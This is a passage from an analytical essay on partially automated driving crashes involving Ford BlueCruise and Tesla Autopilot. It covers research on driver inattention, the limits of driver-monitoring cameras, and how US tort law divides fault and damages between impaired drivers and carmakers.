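Drivers lose some of their attention because they are no longer steering. A driver's eyes normally guide her hands, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, explains that this link breaks down when the car steers itself. Drivers lose the rest of their attention as their trust in the system grows.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, has measured how drivers' behavior changes as they get used to partial automation. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo that steers itself but requires hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than off.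 They drove in three groups, with different versions of the software. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, whose members drove a lot on highways, was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout.

The other study gave a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The car checked their attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. In about 12,000 miles with the system on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while warnings that escalated fell by 64 percent. Escalations fell because the drivers had learned how soon to nudge the wheel, not because they had become more careful. They spent more of the time around each alert looking away or doing something else.

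These are small samples of volunteers using older software. Attention also does not always decline with practice. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* found that drivers looked away from the road about 20 percent of the time on each of five drives, with no significant change. Individual glances away tended to get longer, but the fifth drive was much like the second.

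The system's design also affects how drivers use it. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, a survey of 604 owners, found that users of all three makers' systems were more likely to do things other than driving when the system was on. The NTSB notes that the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent, depending on the maker. One finding favors Ford's BlueCruise, which stays on when the driver makes small steering corrections, whereas some rival systems switch off. In a survey of 1,260 owners, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that people with systems like Ford's were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous.

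### Drunk and drowsy supervisors

Much less is known about people who are already impaired when they switch the system on. The Associated Press's *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety* (2026) reports that members at the NTSB's hearing on the Ford crashes worried that drunk or drugged drivers seem to think a driver assistance system can help them drive. That is plausible, but direct evidence is scarce. So few researchers had tested how a drunk person would take over from an automated system that *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving*, a review of 53 articles, looked for clues in manual driving.

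One test-track experiment comes close to the Philadelphia situation. Twenty-six people drove sober and then with a target blood alcohol content of 0.1 percent, in manual, assisted or autonomous mode. Alcohol changed where they looked in all three modes. The effect was clearest when they also had a visually demanding task, because they then looked away from the road for longer at a time. Alcohol and a phone may therefore impair a driver more together than either does alone. The Philadelphia driver had probably drunk more than these volunteers.

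Drowsiness may be the larger problem. Researchers have estimated that up to one in five fatal crashes involves a drowsy driver. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) raises the concern that partial automation makes people more willing to drive when they are tired. It also describes the research so far as limited and mostly based on the earliest versions of these systems.

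The car can contribute to an impaired driver's crash by encouraging her to drive at all or by encouraging her to stop watching the road, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In Philadelphia, the NTSB found signs of the second. It had no evidence of the first, since it could not interview the driver or find out how well she knew BlueCruise. If she would have driven home drunk in any car, BlueCruise did not cause her to drive.

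### What Ford's monitor missed

A camera that watches the driver is supposed to keep automation from making the driver inattentive. Ford's camera triggered an alert after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, but the NTSB found that a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 without ever triggering an alert, with her eyes off the road 96 percent of the time. At 72 mph, she would travel about 500 feet between glances.

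The camera also could not distinguish between a driver watching the road and one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It sat on the steering column and pointed at the driver's face, so it had no view of anything above the wheel. Investigators put a test driver in another Mach-E and had him copy the Philadelphia driver's posture while looking at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, whether the phone was upright or sideways. The Philadelphia driver had already received one alert for looking away, and the NTSB thinks she was probably holding the phone where it would not set off another. If so, the monitor influenced how she misused the car but did not stop her.

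Ford did not design the monitor to detect drowsiness or intoxication. The car had a separate drowsiness feature, but it relied on detecting irregular steering, so it worked only while the driver was steering. Switching on BlueCruise therefore disabled the car's only check on whether she was alert enough to supervise the system.

A better monitor is possible. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating program, now expects cars to detect a phone held high on the wheel and to alert drivers who look away for three seconds. It also expects another kind of warning when short glances add up to ten seconds in any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets that count. These criteria date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what Ford should have built in 2022. The NTSB also credits Ford with doing better than carmakers that sensed only force on the wheel. Two weeks after its report, the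 NTSB (2026) sent letters asking Ford to make similar improvements in new cars.

The Board requested alcohol detection from NHTSA, not in its letter to Ford. It repeated a 2022 recommendation that all new cars carry a system able to prevent or limit driving if it detects that the driver is impaired by alcohol. Congress had already ordered a rule on impaired-driving technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline. When the NTSB reported in March 2026, NHTSA planned to finish analyzing public comments that November and had set no date for proposing a rule.

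It is less clear that Ford could have detected a drunk driver than that it could have detected a phone. *Assessment of Driver Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment Detection* reviewed 331 technologies and found no commercial product that could estimate a driver's impairment. In *The relationship of measures of eye behavior and driving performance*, 36 people drove a simulator in front of a camera as their breath alcohol fell from 0.100 to 0.055 grams per 210 liters. Two of the camera's measurements were significantly associated with being over a given alcohol level. This result is promising, but a device must be far more reliable before it is used to stop people from driving.

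### The San Antonio crash

In the San Antonio crash on 24 February 2024, a Ford hit a stationary Honda, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford driver showed no signs of intoxication and knew the system well, having driven the car nearly 12,000 miles. The Honda was in plain view for about 12 seconds, so he had more time to react than the Philadelphia driver. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

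He was following directions to a charging station on the center screen. The monitor alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and he looked up both times. His last three glances at the road each lasted 0.4 seconds or less, but that was long enough to reset the timer, and the monitor classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds in the last half minute, which is more than Euro NCAP's ten-second limit.

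This crash makes it harder to treat Philadelphia as simply a drunk-driving case. A sober man in the same model of car also failed to react to a stopped vehicle, and the monitor missed his inattention too. Alcohol may still have made a difference in Philadelphia. The two drivers were distracted in different ways, and nobody can tell from two crashes, both investigated because people died, how often sober drivers in their position would have stopped in time.

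The San Antonio crash also involved alcohol, but it was the Honda driver who had been drinking. That may explain why his car was in the road, but it cannot explain why the Ford failed to stop. A file that records only "alcohol involved" would make the two crashes look alike, even though alcohol may have created the hazard in San Antonio and, in the other crash, impaired the person who was supposed to notice the hazard.

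### Does the driver's conduct let the manufacturer off?

Even if a court finds that Ford's wrongdoing was a factual cause of the Philadelphia deaths, Ford can still argue that the driver's conduct cut off its liability. Lawyers call a later act that helps to cause the harm an *intervening act*. If it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability, it is a *superseding cause*. Courts traditionally reserved this label for extraordinary or unforeseeable acts. Under Section 34 of the Restatement, when somebody else's independent act also caused the harm, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful.

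In Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting, a 1980 New York case, a contractor had put only a flimsy barrier around a roadside excavation. A driver with epilepsy who had not taken his medication had a seizure and drove through the barrier into a worker. The contractor blamed the driver. The court held that a jury could still find the contractor liable, even though nobody could have predicted a seizure, because a proper barrier should have guarded against cars entering the site.

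Under this rule, the outcome for Ford depends on what it did wrong. If Ford was careless because its monitor counted looking at a phone as looking at the road, the risk was that drivers would stop watching and hit something. That is what happened, so the driver's inattention cannot be a superseding cause. Ford could argue that the risk was only that sober drivers would get bored, but that would be unconvincing, because a gaze monitor is meant to detect when drivers look away, whatever the reason.

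Product liability law reaches much the same conclusion through *foreseeable misuse*, meaning wrong uses that a manufacturer should expect and design for. Phone use is clearly foreseeable. In 2020, after a crash in Mountain View, California, in which a driver had been playing a game on his phone, the NTSB called for monitoring standards that would account for foreseeable misuse. The problem was therefore public knowledge before Ford sold Level 2 cars. Drunk driving is also foreseeable, even though it is a crime. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes that involved a drunk driver. In a survey by AAA, the American motoring organization, 7 percent of drivers said they had driven after drinking in the past 30 days.

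Manufacturers answer that they warned people. Ford's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road and recommended against using handheld devices, and the Philadelphia driver got an alert less than half a minute before the crash. Level 2 automation, by definition, leaves the driver responsible. Above all, she chose to drink, and nothing about BlueCruise made her do so. On this view, a company that sells a legal product with clear instructions should not have to pay because an adult ignored them and broke the law.

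The reply is that warnings do little to keep people attentive, and that the companies know this. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people in a simulator reached a bend that the automation could not handle, and all of them left the lane. When the car later braked for no reason, 25 of them failed to override the braking with the accelerator. Half of the 32 had been given the kind of information found in a car manual, so at least nine of the 25 had received it. The study concludes that legal expectations of drivers should be reconsidered. Advertising can also undercut a warning. The Associated Press reports that the NTSB's chair played a Ford commercial at the hearing in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed.

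The law is divided on how much a warning excuses. The newer Restatement on product liability says a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. The older one lets a seller who gives a warning assume people will heed it. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined in 2014 to adopt the newer version, which may help Ford in that state.

The reply is much stronger for the driver's phone use than for her drinking. Ford could expect BlueCruise to make drivers less attentive, and it controlled the design of the monitor. But Ford did not supply the alcohol and may have had no workable way to detect it. The problem of the silent alarm and the drunk nurse also arises here, because a driver who looked up from her phone could still have been too drunk to react in time.

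### The comparison with bars

Bars offer a precedent for holding a business liable for what its impaired customers do. American courts used to hold that the drinking, not the sale, was the legal cause of a drunk customer's crash, so the bar owed the victim nothing. That began to change in the mid-twentieth century. In Rappaport v. Nichols (1959), New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed a claim against taverns that had served an underage customer before he was in a fatal collision, reasoning that a crash was a foreseeable result of serving him. Many states now impose this kind of liability by statute. In Pennsylvania, a bar that serves a visibly drunk adult can be liable to a stranger he then hurts elsewhere.

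The comparison is useful because a customer's own bad choice does not automatically protect the business that made it more likely. But a bar sells the alcohol that impairs the driver, while Ford sold only a system that may have made a drunk driver less attentive. A bar's liability in Pennsylvania also depends on what its staff could see, and although Ford's camera was pointed at the driver's face, nothing in the car could detect that she was drunk. Finally, lane-keeping and automatic braking might sometimes help a drunk person drive better, whereas another drink never does.

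The comparison would be closer if cars could detect alcohol. A manufacturer whose car detected that the driver was drunk and still let her switch on hands-free mode would be in much the same position as a bartender who could see that a customer had drunk too much.

### Direct and indirect effects

Statistics can separate the car's influence on the driver from its other effects. The driver's attention is a *mediator*, something that a cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The *indirect effect* of automation is the part that passes through attention, and the *direct effect* is everything else, such as the effect of better or worse braking.

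In an invented example, attentive drivers have 3 crashes per 100,000 hazards, and inattentive drivers have 30. Drivers are inattentive 5 percent of the time without automation and 20 percent of the time with it. If p is the proportion of time they are inattentive, the crash rate per 100,000 hazards is 3(1 − p) + 30p, or 3 + 27p.

| Per 100,000 hazards | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
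| Crashes with an attentive driver | 2.85 | 2.40 |
| Crashes with an inattentive driver | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| All crashes | 4.35 | 8.40 |

Automation nearly doubles the crash rate. The whole rise of 4.05 is indirect, because attentive and inattentive drivers are each exactly as safe as before, but automation makes drivers inattentive more often. If investigators write "driver inattention" whenever the driver was not watching, and go no further, they assign none of the rise to automation. Worse, crashes with an attentive driver fall from 2.85 to 2.40, so anyone who judged the system only by those crashes would think it had made driving slightly safer.

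In reality, automation may also help. Suppose better braking cuts the rates to 2 crashes for attentive drivers and 20 for inattentive ones. The rate with automation is then 2 + 18p. To find the direct effect, we switch automation on but hold inattention at 5 percent, which lowers the rate from 4.35 to 2.90. To find the indirect effect, we then let inattention rise to 20 percent, which raises the rate to 5.60:

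- Direct effect: 2.90 − 4.35 = −1.45
- Indirect effect: 5.60 − 2.90 = +2.70
- Total effect: 5.60 − 4.35 = +1.25

The braking saves lives, but the lost attention causes more deaths than the braking prevents. A good monitor could reverse this result, because the system makes driving safer overall if inattention stays below about 13 percent.

The size of each effect depends on the order in which we make the changes, because the better braking does more good when drivers are inattentive. If we let inattention rise first, the indirect effect is +4.05, and the better braking then contributes −2.80. The total is still +1.25, but the harm that passes through the driver looks 50% larger than if we improve the braking first. A manufacturer and a plaintiff could each pick the order that suits them without making an arithmetical mistake.

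The NTSB cites an IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models, which found that cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. Level 2 may have little effect of any kind, or perhaps it has a benefit that drivers' reduced attention cancels out. We can't determine which from total crash rates.

Crash rates also depend on who switches the system on. If people turn it on because they are drunk, tired or want to use their phones, they will crash more often with it on even if it doesn't affect their attention. To isolate the system's effect, researchers would need to compare similar drivers on similar trips with the system on and off, and to know where the drivers were looking. Gaze data may be missing after a crash. The monitor in each of the two Fords saved only the last five seconds of the driver's gaze before impact.

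## Comparative negligence: how fault percentages are set and what they cost

When a jury finds that a driver and a carmaker both wrongfully caused a death, it assigns each a percentage of fault under *comparative negligence*. An injured person who was also at fault gets a percentage too, and recovers less money as a result. The judge then uses the state's rules to convert the percentages into damages. These rules vary so much that the same percentages can lead to an award of millions of dollars in one state and nothing in another.

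### What the jury weighs

American juries get little guidance on how to set fault percentages. The best-known statement of what they should consider is section 8 of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), which lists two factors. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they knew about the risk or were indifferent to it. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm, which depends on things like how remote the conduct was and when each person acted.

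On the first factor, the Philadelphia driver's drinking, speed and probable phone use count against her. Ford's engineers had made their design choices years earlier, some for good safety reasons, but Ford could not claim that phone use was a surprise. On the second factor, the driver had the last chance to brake, while Ford's choices mattered only through what she and the car did that night. A jury could split the fault 95/5 or 60/40, and no formula would prove either split wrong.

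The fault percentages a jury picks do not measure causation. Suppose two nurses in two hospitals each miss the same software error, and both patients die. One nurse is drunk. The other is at the end of a double shift that her hospital ordered, and is just as likely to miss the error. Their causal roles are identical, but most juries would probably assign the drunk nurse a larger percentage of the fault.

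The percentages also depend on which parties are on the verdict form. Suppose a jury would give a nurse 60 percent, the software's maker 30 and the hospital 10. If the law shields the hospital and the jury may not assign it a share, a jury with the same view of the case would give the nurse 67 percent and the maker 33, even though the patient died in the same way. The Restatement's commentary avoids the phrase "shares of causation" because it would suggest that a court can divide a single injury by cause.

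Courts can divide some harms by cause. Schachtman Law quotes section 433A of the older Restatement, under which courts divide damages among causes if there are "distinct harms" or a reasonable basis for determining each cause's contribution. If two people shoot the same victim, one in the arm and one in the leg, each pays for one wound. A death in a crash is usually indivisible. The closest case to an exception is a victim who would have been injured but not killed in a better-designed car.

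### How the law judges an impaired supervisor

A person bears a share of the fault for negligence only if they were less careful than a reasonable person would have been. For an impaired supervisor, that comparison depends on the cause of the impairment.

The law holds people who choose to drink to a sober person's standard, so drunkenness is no excuse, but it isn't automatically negligent. In Robinson v. Pioche, an 1855 California case, a drunk man fell into an uncovered hole in a sidewalk. The court let him recover damages, saying that a drunk man is as entitled to a safe street as a sober one "and much more in need of it." Driving is different because drunk driving is a crime, and courts usually treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself. The other side must still show that the drinking contributed to the harm.

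The law is more lenient toward sudden illness. Under the third Restatement, a person who loses consciousness or control through physical illness is negligent only if they could reasonably have foreseen it. In Hammontree v. Jenner (1971), a California driver with epilepsy had a seizure and crashed into a bicycle shop. He had gone more than a decade without a seizure and was taking his medication. The jury found for him, and the appeals court declined to hold him liable without proof of negligence. The driver in Derdiarian has a weaker defense because he had skipped his medication.

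A supervisor who was not negligent gets zero percent of the fault, so the other parties' shares must add up to 100 percent. If a stroke had disabled the Philadelphia driver and a jury still found Ford's design defective, Ford's share would probably be far larger than if she had been drunk, even though the car would have behaved the same way.

Tiredness usually counts as negligence because it has warning signs. In Bushnell v. Bushnell (1925), Connecticut's highest court reasoned that people seldom fall asleep without warning, so a driver who nods off has probably ignored the signs. The question then becomes whether the driver was negligent in continuing to drive. If an employer's schedule caused the tiredness, the employer may also bear a share of the fault.

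The law has no special rule for drivers whose attention drifts because the automation has been working well. A jury compares them with a reasonably careful driver, who is supposed to keep watching. Research on Level 2 systems suggests that few people do this reliably for long, so most drivers fall short of the standard. In practice, plaintiffs use this research to raise the manufacturer's share of the fault rather than to excuse the driver.

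### From percentages to money

A hypothetical case shows how much the rules matter. A tired driver is using a Level 2 system when a truck pulls out in front of her. Neither she nor the system reacts, and her injuries from the crash come to $1 million. The jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to her, 30 percent to the carmaker and 20 percent to the truck driver, who has no insurance and no money.

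What she is owed depends on how her state treats an injured person's own fault:

- Under *pure comparative negligence*, her damages fall by her own share, however large it is. She is owed $500,000. California and New York use this rule.
- Under a *51% bar*, she recovers nothing if she was more than half at fault. At exactly half, she is still owed $500,000. Pennsylvania and Texas use this rule.
- Under a *50% bar*, she loses everything once her share reaches half, so she is owed nothing. Georgia and Colorado use this rule.
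- Under *contributory negligence*, any fault of her own normally defeats her claim. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia keep this older rule, as does the District of Columbia in most cases.

How much she can collect depends on a separate rule about defendants. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, so she gets $300,000 from the carmaker and nothing from the truck driver, who cannot pay. Under *joint and several liability*, she can make the carmaker pay the whole $500,000. The carmaker may then claim $200,000 back from the truck driver, but it won't be able to collect.

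| Rule on the injured person's fault | Collected under several liability | Collected under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| 51% bar | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% bar | $0 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

If the injured person is a blameless passenger with the same injuries, none of the four rules on her fault reduces her claim, and only the rule for dividing damages among defendants matters. Under several liability, the carmaker pays her $300,000 and she has to pursue the tired driver for $500,000. Under joint and several liability, the carmaker may have to pay the full $1 million, more than three times its share.

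Pennsylvania, where the Philadelphia crash happened, mixes the two. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes the state's older law, which let an injured person collect the entire judgment from a single wrongdoer. Since 2011, most defendants have paid only their own share, but one who is at least 60 percent at fault can be made to pay everything. Suppose a jury awarded the two families $10 million and split the fault 80/20 between the driver and Ford. Ford would owe $2 million. The driver would be liable for all $10 million but probably could not pay it, since Pennsylvania required drivers in 2024 to carry only $30,000 of insurance for all the people hurt in one crash.

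The same statute keeps joint liability for a bar that illegally serves a drunk customer. A bar with 5 percent of the fault could therefore owe the whole $10 million while Ford, with 20 percent, owed $2 million.

Even Ford's $2 million is uncertain. In Spencer v. Johnson (2021), a state appeals court suggested that the 2011 statute applies only if the injured person's own negligence is at issue. Several federal judges have declined to follow that reading. If the state court is right, Ford could owe blameless victims the full $10 million, so it would have a strong reason to argue that the two men were careless to be standing on a highway.

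### Benavides v. Tesla

In Benavides v. Tesla, the Florida case that Wright used to test his rule on causation, a jury weighed the roles of a distracted supervisor and a Level 2 system. The driver, George McGee, was not drunk. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out most of the facts.

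On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a nearly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, which capped its speed at 45 mph on such roads. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, and the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign. The car's sensors detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. It ran through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck the two people who had parked it there. They had stopped to look at the stars, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered broken bones and a brain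 injury.

McGee never disputed his part in the crash. "I dropped my phone and looked down," he told the police. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also knew that stopping at signs was his job. But he had believed that a car on Autopilot would not hit a parked car.

Tesla had a record of the driver's habits, including 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of ownership. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue using Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash, and one more chime would have given him another.

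The plaintiffs identified three design flaws and argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla responded in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash (Tesla, 2025).

| What the plaintiffs said Tesla should have done | Tesla's answer on causation |
|---|---|
| Block Autopilot on roads it was not designed for | McGee knew the road and the stop sign, and would have driven just as recklessly without Autopilot |
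| Watch the driver's eyes with a camera instead of checking for hands on the wheel | His hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and a camera would not have changed a reckless driver's behavior |
| Brake automatically for hazards outside the lane | No car sold in 2019 could have avoided this crash |

Tesla's main argument was that McGee had taken over from the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, so he was driving the car himself. This is a good answer to the claim that the cruise control should have slowed down. It is a weaker answer to the claim about monitoring, because pressing the pedal doesn't show that the driver is watching the road. Wright assumed that the accelerator had overridden the emergency braking, but the two sides disagreed about that.

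They also described the warnings differently. Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The pretrial ruling mentions a visual alert 66 seconds before impact that the cruise control would not brake, and no further alerts until Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash.

The plaintiffs' weakest point was the but-for test. One of their experts, Alan Moore, accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Missy Cummings, who also testified for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be "speculative" to say McGee would have left his phone alone. The 23 strikeouts help the plaintiffs here. If Tesla had shut McGee out of Autopilot after the fifth or the tenth, he would have had to steer that night and might have been less willing to bend down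 at 62 mph, though that is still a guess about his behavior.

### What 33 percent was worth

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. McGee was not a defendant at trial because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Florida has allowed juries to assign fault to someone who is not a defendant since Fabre v. Marin (1993). An absent driver has no lawyer at trial, so the victims' lawyers end up arguing for him, because every percentage point they take off his share is added to the company's. In this trial, they conceded that McGee was negligent but argued that Tesla had allowed him to be negligent.

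The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo, who had asked for $54 million. Each percentage point of fault was therefore worth $1.29 million. Florida uses several liability, so Tesla owed 33 percent of the total, or about $42.6 million. The other $86.4 million was McGee's share, which he will not pay, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025).

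If McGee had been the injured plaintiff, his 67 percent share of the fault could have left him with nothing. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver with that share would collect nothing in most states. For comparison, the table assumes that his losses would also have been $129 million.

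| Who was hurt | Rule | Tesla pays in compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders | Several liability, as in Florida | $42.6 million |
| Bystanders | Joint and several liability | Up to $129 million |
| McGee | Pure comparative negligence, as in Florida until 2023 | $42.6 million |
| McGee | 50% bar, 51% bar or contributory negligence | $0 |

Florida has since moved to the harsher rule. The current statute, as the Florida Senate publishes it, denies all damages to anyone "greater than 50 percent at fault" for their own harm, except in medical negligence cases. The amount a carmaker owes can therefore depend more on whether the crash injured the driver or a bystander than on how badly the company designed the car.

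The jury also awarded $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, against Tesla alone. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

If Tesla is right about the law, the fault percentages also affect the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The award fits under the cap if the base is the full $129 million, which makes the cap $387 million, but exceeds it if the base is Tesla's share, which makes the cap $127.7 million. Tesla argued for the smaller base, and also argued that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of its share, which would reduce its total bill to about $85 million. If the cap follows Tesla's share, each percentage point of fault could change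 that bill by more than $5 million.

Tesla also challenged its 33 percent share, arguing that McGee's should have been "much closer to 100%". A judge can order a new trial if a jury's percentages go against the clear weight of the evidence, but showing that a number is badly wrong is hard when the jury gives no reasons for it. Tesla also complained that the jurors had heard a great deal about matters that could not have caused the crash, such as Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars and the company's handling of the crash data. That complaint has some force, because nobody can tell how much of the 33 percent came from the braking system and how much from annoyance at the company. The annoyance may have been deserved, since two months after the verdict the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations over crash data that it had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's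 *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did several business and legal groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its brief that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane might also brake for hazards that aren't there. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that a company should never pay punitive damages when the jury assigns most of the fault to someone else. The appeal was still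 pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

### Keeping the drunk driver out of the trial

Because McGee was sober, Benavides cannot show how a jury would divide fault with a drunk supervisor. An earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, which Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* mentions, involved a driver who had been drinking. The jury cleared Tesla, so it never had to divide the fault.

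The Florida Supreme Court had faced a similar problem with an ordinary car in *Karen D’amario v. Ford Motor Company* (2001). Clifford Harris, a minor, was a passenger in a car that hit a tree. The driver, his friend, had allegedly been drinking and was speeding. According to CaseBriefsCo's *D’amario v. Ford Motor Co*, a witness saw a fire near the engine. Some minutes later, the fire spread and the car exploded. Harris lost three limbs. He blamed a defective electrical relay for the fire, and Ford blamed the driver.

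This was a *crashworthiness* case, in which the plaintiff accuses the manufacturer of making the injuries worse, not of causing the crash. The court held that the jury should look at what caused the additional injuries, so the driver's role in the first impact was irrelevant. According to a Florida Senate analysis of the ruling, evidence that the driver in such a case was intoxicated would generally be improper. The court compared the manufacturer to a doctor who botches surgery on a crash victim. The doctor can't reduce what he owes by pointing out that the patient caused the crash.

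Most states did not follow this approach, and carmakers fought it in Florida. Roth (2004), in *The Florida Supreme Court needs a second look*, urged the court to reconsider a rule that protected even drunk drivers who sued over crashes they had caused. In 2011 the legislature overruled D'Amario by statute and said it intended the change to apply retroactively. Florida juries in crashworthiness cases must now consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident. *The Importance of D’Amario v. Ford and How it Protects Florida’s Consumers* (2011), published while the bill was pending, had warned that the change would hurt consumers as well as crash victims.

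D'Amario would not have helped the plaintiffs in Benavides even if it were still law, because they accused Tesla of helping to cause the first impact, and McGee's distraction also helped cause it. Claims about automatic braking are harder to classify. If the families in Philadelphia argued that the Ford should have slowed from 72 to 39 mph before it hit the Elantra, they would be claiming that the crash was worse than it needed to be, which resembles a crashworthiness claim. But the braking system works before the impact, when the drunk driver is still supposed to be watching the road.

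Florida has a separate statute, section 768.36, for plaintiffs who were under the influence of alcohol or drugs when they were injured. A plaintiff recovers nothing if her normal faculties were impaired or her blood alcohol level was at least 0.08, and if that influence caused her to be more than 50 percent at fault for her own harm. A driver with the Philadelphia driver's alcohol level and 80 percent of the fault would get nothing. If the jury found her 45 percent at fault, she could recover 55 percent of her losses.

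The statute made a bigger difference before 2023, when a sober driver who was 80 percent at fault could still recover 20 percent of the damages. The general bar now blocks that driver's recovery too, so in a car case drinking matters mainly because it may lead the jury to set the driver's share of fault above 50 percent.

### Can a jury weigh drunkenness against a design?

The first argument for letting juries compare a drunk driver's fault with the manufacturer's is that the manufacturer otherwise pays the driver's share as well as its own. That is hard to defend when the driver is the plaintiff, because she would be passing the cost of her drinking on to the company and, through its prices, to other customers.

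Leaving out the drinking can also mislead the jury about causation. Jurors who didn't know about the alcohol might assume that a better warning would have made the Philadelphia driver brake, when she may have been too drunk to respond. So even under D'Amario's approach, a court would have to admit the evidence on causation and trust the jurors to ignore it when they set the percentages.

The driver's conduct and the manufacturer's are hard to place on one scale. The driver made a reckless choice on one night, while the manufacturer made a choice about thousands of cars, usually after weighing costs and benefits, and few of its engineers could have pictured this crash. The comparison is even stranger under *strict liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product whether or not it was careless. The Washington Legal Foundation says Benavides went to trial only on strict-liability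 claims. If so, the jury measured McGee's carelessness against a defect that might have involved no carelessness at all. The Restatement addresses this by calling the percentages "responsibility" instead of "fault", but it doesn't explain how jurors should calculate them.

Jurors may also be so angry about the drinking that they stop thinking about the system's design. Experiments on how people divide blame can test whether this happens. If it does, victims recover less, because a drunk driver assigned 90 percent of the fault can seldom pay 90 percent of the damages.

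A more principled objection comes from a New Jersey case, Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing (1972), in which a punch press with no safety guard crushed an 18-year-old worker's hand. The manufacturer said that he had been careless. The court refused to let that defeat his claim, because a guard exists to protect workers from momentary lapses. If the manufacturer could escape liability whenever a worker was careless, its duty to fit a guard would mean very little.

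A camera that watches the driver is a guard of this kind, so a manufacturer that built a poor one should not owe much less because the driver looked away. Like the argument from foreseeable misuse, this reasoning is stronger for a driver who is on the phone, tired or bored than for one who is drunk. It is also much stronger when the injured person is a bystander. The worker in New Jersey lapsed for a moment in a job he had to do, while a drunk driver who sues over her own injuries is asking the manufacturer to pay for a risk she chose to take.

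## How people divide blame in experiments

The jury in Benavides gave no reasons for its percentages, but experiments can show how people arrive at such numbers. Researchers describe an accident to hundreds of people, change one detail between versions, and compare how they assign blame. Most experiments on AI use *vignettes*, which are short invented stories. After reading one, people rate how much each party is to blame, usually from 0 to 100.

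### When the human and the machine both fail

The best-known finding is that people blame the machine less than the human when both fail. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with a main driver and a standby driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's errors. Either could be a human or a machine. In the stories where both made mistakes, the main driver stayed on course toward a pedestrian, the standby driver did nothing, and the pedestrian died. A machine driving with a human on standby is close to Level 2 automation.

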